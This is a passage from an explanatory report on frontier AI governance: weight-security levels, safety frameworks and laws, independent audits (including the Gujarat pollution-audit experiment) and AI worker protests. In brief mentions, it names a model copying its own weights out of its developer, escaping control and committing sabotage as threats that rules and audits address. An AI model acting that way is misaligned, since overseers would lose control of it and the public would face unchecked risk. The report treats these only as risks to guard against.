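| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks; physical limits on how fast data can leave |

Limiting the flow of data works because a model's weights are very large and its answers are small. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the only connection out of the building carries 1 megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy them, and somebody would probably notice. Text answers to users would need only a small part of that connection.

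SL5 is a distant goal. The RAND team thought it would take new technology and help from governments' security agencies, so no company could meet a campaign's demand to reach it by next year.

Developers' public documents mostly give security targets and recommendations, and seldom the level a developer has already reached. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly SL2 for most of its thresholds in 2025, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's July 2026 policy also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, and for a model that could automate AI research.

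Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, however, and does not promise to meet it alone. For the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects and close logging of its own AI development, but no particular level of protection. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

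ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. SL3 should stop insiders, among other attackers, but ASL-3 has not covered sophisticated insiders since May 2025. The measures Anthropic (2026) lists from its 2024 plans for ASL-3 still illustrate what protecting weights involves. Staff would need a colleague's approval and a physical security key to reach the weights, would get only temporary access, and might come across fake weights planted to catch thieves.

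OpenAI's posts about Astra mention stronger encryption and "enhanced model weight protections" but give no RAND level. An investor or large customer could ask both companies which level their unreleased models meet now and who checked.

### From the Seoul commitments to law

The best-known voluntary commitments on safety frameworks date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu, and a few joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to use its framework to set its own thresholds for when a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them and describe what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model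 at all. They also promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks.

Several laws now require something similar. The table draws on METR's summary of them; "operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model.

| Rules | Who they cover | What the public gets to see | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories with models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Companies had to comply from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
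| California's SB 53 | For most duties, developers of a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The framework, and a report with each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and an edited copy of a yearly outside audit | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

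The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed its Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show the European Commission by other means that it meets the same legal duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes guidance that companies in this position may face more requests for information.

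Signatories to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A new frontier model normally needs outside evaluators too, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days with the model.

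Each signatory must name the attackers it intends to stop. At a minimum, these must include both outside attackers who don't work for a state and insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3.

SB 53 leaves more of the framework's content to the company but makes it publish more. A large developer's framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. Kodama and Chen quote the law as covering "unreleased model weights", while the published scopes of most certificates leave unclear whether they cover unreleased models. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.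 It must also report to California's emergency services office every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, but the public has no right to see those reports.

This law sets a fairly low threshold for what it calls "catastrophic". The term covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a weapon built with AI help, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

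The training threshold is easy to check, but it may become less useful as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the AI Office can add a model below it or exempt one above it.

### Turning a yardstick into a demand

Many demands on AI companies read something like this:

> We call on the company to apply appropriate safeguards and industry-leading security to its most advanced models.

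Management could agree to this the same afternoon and change nothing. A stronger version borrows its definitions from documents that already exist:

> By June 30, 2027, the company will protect the weights of every model it has rated High or Critical for cybersecurity, released or not, to RAND's SL3. These protections will treat the company's own staff and AI agents as possible attackers. An independent security firm will test these protections every year, and the company will publish the firm's conclusion and any exceptions within 30 days. The company will add this commitment to the framework it publishes under SB 53.

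The company's own ratings decide which models the demand covers, which leaves less to dispute later. RAND's report lists measures for each level, so the security firm has specific things to check. The phrase "including unreleased models" extends the demand to models in training or internal testing.

The last clause matters because the leading developers keep more than one document. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU Code. Its Preparedness Framework, which contains the halt rule, includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents. A company can be fined for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but it may face no penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

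Astra's release suggests another demand. Before testing a model, the company should publish which test results would lead it to hold the model back. This would take very little effort, and it would make it much harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever the safeguards achieved was enough.

A developer asked to commit to SL4 will probably give the answer Anthropic has already given, that it can't commit to this alone. But Anthropic's policy also includes a promise to delay its own models if it has strong evidence that every rival with a similarly advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs. A stakeholder could ask several developers for the same conditional promise on SL4, with a date and an agreed way of checking. Each developer would risk much less by agreeing to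 this than by committing alone.

People without time to study several frameworks can start with METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample written for an imaginary developer that anyone is free to copy. METR based it mainly on a draft of the EU Code and doesn't present it as ideal, but readers can compare a real company's framework with it to quickly see which parts are missing.

### Companies write their own thresholds

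A developer that sets its own thresholds can put them so high that no model reaches them, or word the safeguards so loosely that it always passes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, made both complaints. It called the Critical threshold for cyberattacks "extremely high" and found it very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough. Astra reached the Critical threshold within about a year and a half. The complaint about safeguards has held up better, since OpenAI decided how much assurance was enough for Astra only after it needed to know.

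Companies can also change their rules as they approach a threshold. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 must protect against. It said that few employees could steal the weights, and that many people were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking the model than by stealing it. This reasoning may well be right, but the timing was awkward. OpenAI is now revising its framework as well, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). SB 53 may encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less.

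The best reply is that anyone can check and compare published thresholds. Outsiders know about the change to ASL-3 because Anthropic publishes old versions of its framework and a list of changes. OpenAI's announcements about Astra used the definition of Critical from sixteen months earlier, so readers could see that the company had not changed it to let the model through. When the revised framework appears, they can check it against the old one to see whether the halt rule is still there.

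OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 starts at more than fifty. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks, but the table of thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy has none, although SB 53 and the EU Code both require the company to address that risk somewhere. A customer or shareholder could reasonably ask Anthropic where it does so, and at what point it would hold a model back.

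SB 53 relies on the same reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and publish the evidence while government bodies check their claims. The report says this should produce better evidence for later laws, but it does not treat SB 53 as sufficient on its own.

Publishing a threshold lets outsiders check its wording, but not whether the company tested the model hard enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research, but most of the evidence that Astra's safeguards worked came from OpenAI itself. Readers have to take the company's own results on trust unless someone independent can examine the model, the test records and the systems that hold the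 weights.

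## Independent audits and who pays for them

A published safety framework doesn't show whether staff ran the promised tests on the version customers now use, or whether somebody left out a bad result. An auditor can ask for the test logs, repeat some of the tests and interview the people who approved the release.

Publishing more would only partly solve this. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, or of how a company guards its weights, would also be useful to criminals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent experts examine such material in confidence and publish their conclusions. These auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate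 AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing more audits, though they are also among the few people who have tried anything similar.

### What an audit should cover

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** people use a system for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons.
- **Unintended behaviour:** a system does harm nobody asked for, such as permanently deleting important files.
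- **Information security:** someone steals or tampers with model weights, research or users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** people come to harm through their dealings with a system, for instance by becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every case that involved frontier AI and did great harm. It deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. California's SB 53 doesn't cover the social harms, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with that law would miss them.

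An accurate audit of a single model can still mislead. Auditors may test the public chatbot while staff use an internal version with far wider permissions. The company may loosen the model's filters a week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may answer it when the request is split across several. A company may also guard its public service well but leave its training machines exposed.

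Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who can overrule a safety decision. They include hardware because a full account of what the chips were doing could reveal a training run the company never mentioned.

### Four levels of assurance

Customers and investors learn little from the word "audit" alone, because it could mean three weeks of testing or permanent monitoring of every data centre. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A high AAL doesn't mean a company is safe, since an auditor could establish with very high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

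The dates in the table are forecasts from January 2026, and the costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a system, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
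| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | That the parts not sampled resemble the rest, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, training data and relevant internal messages, with the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
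| AAL-4, very high | Permanent monitoring, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even assuming that it tried to evade them | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts a company's written description of how it trained a model. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and checks that the model under test is the one customers use. An AAL-2 audit can expose careless safety work and cherry-picked test results, but it probably wouldn't expose a company that set out to hide a training run. AAL-3 is meant for that kind of deception. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's developers under a treaty.

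Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. "Leading" could mean, for example, any company that came within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

The higher levels are hard to reach because auditors would have to know that nothing important is missing from what they see, yet someone can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry model weights out of a building on a USB stick. The most informative evidence is also often the most secret. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but only on small models.

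The fee for an AAL-2 audit is unlikely to deter a leading developer. Even for a company just large enough for most of SB 53's duties to apply, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of annual revenue. Staff time, delay and the exposure of secrets are probably bigger obstacles.

### What evaluators have been able to see

In 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. A select few got in before release, rarely for more than a few weeks and often only for days. By January 2026, the deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew private evaluators to have had consisted of:

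- tests through an API, including on versions trained to comply with any request;
- the model's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before answering;
- some internal documents and private assurances from the company;
- one interview with a member of staff.

In one of the best cases, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage. METR examined Anthropic's reasoning, its test results and its descriptions of how it used and safeguarded the models. Because METR had seen unredacted material, it could also comment publicly on whether Anthropic's cuts to the published version were reasonable, whereas ordinary readers can't tell whether a cut hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count this among the first AAL-1 audits. Much of the evidence still came from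 Anthropic.

Evaluators had almost no access to training data, source code or the inner workings of models. Most of what happens inside the companies, including how they use their unreleased systems, was equally closed to them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any developer's safety culture. Companies often declined to rule out training on an evaluator's test questions, which could make those questions unreliable for future tests. Some evaluators also found that a provider had changed the model halfway through their work, or had swapped in a weaker one when its servers were busy.

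Outside evaluators examined more sensitive matters in 2026, such as the alignment of OpenAI's Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation of the break-in. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to pursue a problem without such limits. They also think auditors should assume the worst when a company withholds evidence without a good reason.

### An auditor who wants to be invited back

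Developers gave METR and Apollo Research this access voluntarily. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose access to the next model, and a paid evaluator may also lose the next contract. A fee that doesn't depend on the result is a sensible minimum, but the developer could still withhold future access or contracts.

Financial auditors have long struggled to stay independent of the clients who pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm specializing in frontier AI would find it hard to stay below that threshold because there are so few developers to audit.

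These cases show that dependence can lead to serious failures, but not how much difference it makes in an ordinary year. The best evidence on that comes from a field experiment with factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The industrial state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, take samples and report to the state regulator. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

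Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 of these at random to new rules for two years, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
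- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

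Checking even one reading in five deters auditors from inventing results. If the checks are independent and an auditor invents ten readings, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that somebody will repeat at least one of them.

To test the old system, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of the factories still under it, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for particles in smoke as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would not arouse suspicion. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

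The new rules made such false readings about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and gave more factories bad marks under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

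Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports led to severe penalties mainly for the worst polluters. The regulator issued a closure warning or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

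Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Auditors' readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests it helped. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work, and they could still win business by being known as lenient if factories chose their own auditors.

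Gujarat adopted only some of this. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, after waiting three years for a court's approval. In 2019 it still had nobody repeating measurements on site. Without repeat measurements, it is hard to know whether the auditors have gone back to inventing numbers. Two other Indian states studied the reform but made no changes.

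### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that the same audit firms reported differently once the factory no longer chose and paid them. AI developers currently choose their own evaluators. The experiment gives no evidence that these evaluators invent results, but even honest people can soften a conclusion or postpone an awkward question. A rule that protects evaluators from losing the client should also make that less likely.

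AI evaluators depend on developers for access at least as much as for money. Philanthropists already pay for part of their work, but a developer can still deny evaluators access. A central fund to pay auditors would therefore achieve little unless developers also had to give access to whichever auditor the fund chose.

Repeat checks would also be harder for AI models than for chimneys, which two engineers can measure with the same instrument and compare with a legal limit. Teams testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon may use different methods, each for good reasons, and no law sets a pass mark. A second team could still rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. This would catch invented or careless results, but not a badly designed test.

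Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. The experiment drew on dozens of audit firms, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Fewer still can judge biological risks or investigate theft by a foreign state, and a developer would understandably object to an auditor without security vetting. AI auditors also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, which seems right for AI.

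The most important difference is probably in the penalties. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, yet the milder offenders barely reacted to honest audits. An AI company that receives a bad report may face no penalty unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator has decided in advance to act on it.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money besides companies and philanthropists: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers or an industry-wide levy. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. They don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. But Brundage and colleagues call for progress by the end of 2026, before the habit of developers paying their own auditors becomes hard to break. There isn't much time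 before Illinois starts requiring yearly outside audits in January 2028.

A workable version of the Gujarat system might charge each developer a levy based on its revenue and keep a list of approved auditors. An independent body would draw a lead auditor at random from those with the right skills and security vetting, for a term of perhaps three years. The developer could object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. Nobody has tried this with AI. Stakeholders could ask now for a weaker form, in which a developer lets an outside body choose from three or four qualified evaluators and publishes the terms of the contract.

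Conflicts of interest would remain, because many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. A recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction if a long wait would exclude too many experts.

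### Auditing the auditors

After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would set standards for audits and could fine auditors or bar them. It could check an audit by giving a second team the same access and seeing whether that team reached the same conclusion, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. The government would approve the new body's standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries.

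Accreditation would help customers and investors tell serious auditors from the rest. In the paper's scheme, auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialities such as biosecurity. Training academics to audit part-time would quickly enlarge the pool. The British government has started with a broader effort to build trust in AI by launching a consortium on AI assurance with the computing society BCS, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

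Auditors and independent testers also need legal protection. A company whose share price falls after a bad report might sue the auditor, and researchers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of service and lose their accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people who test in good faith, report what they find responsibly and don't misuse it. They warn against drafting it so broadly that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong. Developers could promise much of this now in their own terms of service, so it is one of the easier things to ask them for.

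Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led audits and audit standards lack credibility and undermine better efforts, and that companies' internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing". They want an independent board to take over this work and keep revising its standards, because fixed standards quickly go out of date. In their example, a safety standard that suited ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023. Their argument is directly relevant to developers' plans for an industry body that would certify auditors.

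AI methods change every few months, much of the relevant knowledge has never left the companies, and a board without it could easily write rules that miss the real dangers. These are reasons to consult insiders and hire former insiders. They lend some support to the common argument that only insiders know enough to write the rules or do the checking, but it doesn't follow that developers should decide what counts as a pass or who may audit them. Brundage and colleagues, who worry more than most about the shortage of experts, still want many of the oversight body's board members to come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, is good evidence that expertise can exist outside the companies if somebody pays for it.

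## Open letters, refusals and resignations by AI workers

The people who build an AI model work with it for months, while an outside evaluator may get a few weeks before its release. These workers know which tests went badly and can object while there is still time to change something. They are also hard to replace. Managers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, worry a great deal about people leaving and have laid nobody off in years, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). The technology changes so fast that a replacement's training could be out of date before it ends.

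A credible threat by staff to leave can reverse a company's decision. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, which it did within days. But these employees weren't asking for more caution, and many probably expected their shares to be worth more with Altman in charge. Demands for higher safety standards divide staff more, because they can delay products and lower the value of those shares.

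### How staff press their employer

Petitioning management is the easiest method for workers. In November 2026 more than 500 Google workers petitioned the company to let schools use its search engine without AI features, according to Yildirim's *Google Employees Petition to Let Schools Use Search Without AI* (2026). Google had said that Search would be unavailable to students whose schools ban AI. The demand is specific enough that anyone can check whether Google has met it, which is rare among the letters in this section.

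Management can easily ignore a petition that stays inside the company. A public letter reaches customers, reporters and possible recruits, and shows each worker how many colleagues agree. It also puts the people who sign it at risk, unless they can sign anonymously.

Some workers refuse a particular task. In 2018 a group of Google engineers declined to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed the feature. Refusing works only if few other people can do the job, and an engineer who refuses alone is easy to reassign or dismiss.

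A union takes longer to organise than a resignation, but it can press an employer repeatedly, while a worker can resign only once. Once the employer recognises the union, voluntarily or because the law requires it, the two have to negotiate regularly, and members can strike together if talks fail.

### Project Maven

AI workers won their best-known victory in 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

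The staff got much of what they asked for, but Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and its principles still allowed other military work. The protest probably led Google to leave the project, since the company had shown no sign of wanting to leave before the protest began. The contract was also small for a company of Google's size, so giving it up cost little.

Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Because the pledge was unilateral, Google could withdraw it without asking the employees who had won it. By early May 2026 Google had also signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon for "any lawful governmental purpose", according to The Next Web, which also reports that Google had fired the leaders of the ethics team it created after Maven.

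### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. On February 26 employees of both companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports.

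The letter was partly meant to counter competitive pressure between the companies. If Google's managers expect OpenAI to accept the Pentagon's terms, they have a reason to accept first. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes the signatories' argument that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". By signing the same text, they could show each company that many people at the other wanted to refuse, but they could not commit either company's management to refusing.

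The letter had more than 200 signatures on February 27 (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by March 10 (Fortune, 2026). More than 100 Google AI employees made a similar demand in a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, The Decoder reported.

A day after the open letter appeared, Altman announced that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes how OpenAI hoped to enforce them. OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons, researchers with security clearance would track how the military used them, and OpenAI could keep strengthening its monitoring.

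Altman was already negotiating his own deal with the Pentagon when he made these statements, according to Hvylya, which cites The Atlantic, so they are weaker evidence of the letter's success than they seem. He announced the deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI could argue that its safeguards respected both red lines, but the letter had also asked it to stand with Anthropic, and it had not. People outside the talks cannot tell whether staff opposition led Altman to ask for stronger safeguards or whether he wanted them anyway.

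Google signed its classified deal even though about 600 employees (Fortune, 2026) had signed a protest against it.

Some employees of the two companies also backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the controversy.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter on the pace of AI development, appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

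The workers did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option to pause later rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The number of signatures rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Signatures | Count reported by |
|---|---|---|
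| July 28 | 1,134 | Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* |
| July 29 | 1,224 | Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* |
| July 30 | 1,273 | Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) |
| August 2 | 1,324 | Willison (2026) |

On the first evening, one observer used LinkedIn employee counts to estimate that roughly 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are far below the share of OpenAI's staff who had demanded Altman's return. But an unusual number of senior people signed, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

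OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter by the next day. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its wording. These endorsements don't look like concessions, because Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on June 4, almost eight weeks earlier, and Altman had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

One reading of the executives' support is that they meant it. Since a developer that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, asking the government to act was sensible, and it would have been odd for a chief executive to agree but not sign. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that often criticises AI companies, found such agreement among bitter rivals striking. The executives' support could also help in Washington. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented that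 credible public statements make it politically safer for officials to consider a much wider range of actions.

The companies may have endorsed the letter because it required so little of them. It set no deadline, named no specific measure and required no change to any release schedule. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop, welcomed it as progress but said it was "softpedaling" the danger. Another of Mowshowitz's readers argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, but that this one aimed to change government policy, over which AI researchers might have no more influence than the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons.

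Both readings are probably right about some of the people involved. The letter is good evidence that many staff at AI developers are frightened of how fast AI may advance. But OpenAI and Anthropic didn't resist, so it does little to show that staff can make an employer do something it doesn't want to do.

Some signatories suggested steps a company could take alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more openness about how companies train their most advanced models and use them internally. A second letter asking employers for either step by a fixed date would be a much better test of how far the executives' support goes.

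### Resigning in public

Hajdari (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and left the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either company of faking it. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped.

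The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. But Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. This also matters for his influence on Anthropic, because a resignation without a specific demand gives management nothing to agree to.

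Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, responded to his former colleague Coxon's resignation by publicly agreeing with him about the danger. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes a post in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. There is no public sign that the resignation changed a policy at Anthropic.

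Two resignations in February had drawn similar attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't say why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig left the same week.

Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind because she thought its military contracts didn't require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She then published the company's employment agreement, which barred researchers from ever sharing negative opinions about the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now plans to amend these clauses, including in existing contracts, as a result of her campaign. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that other staff in London were also objecting to the restrictions, so the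 change may not be due to her campaign alone.

Liguori had found a clause that management could change without giving up any business. She left over the military contracts, which are worth much more to Google. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were thinking about their future there, in a report quoted by Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

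### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In April 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's UK offices voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Only union members could vote, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff wanted. In early May their union and a second, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 workers, Computer Weekly reported.

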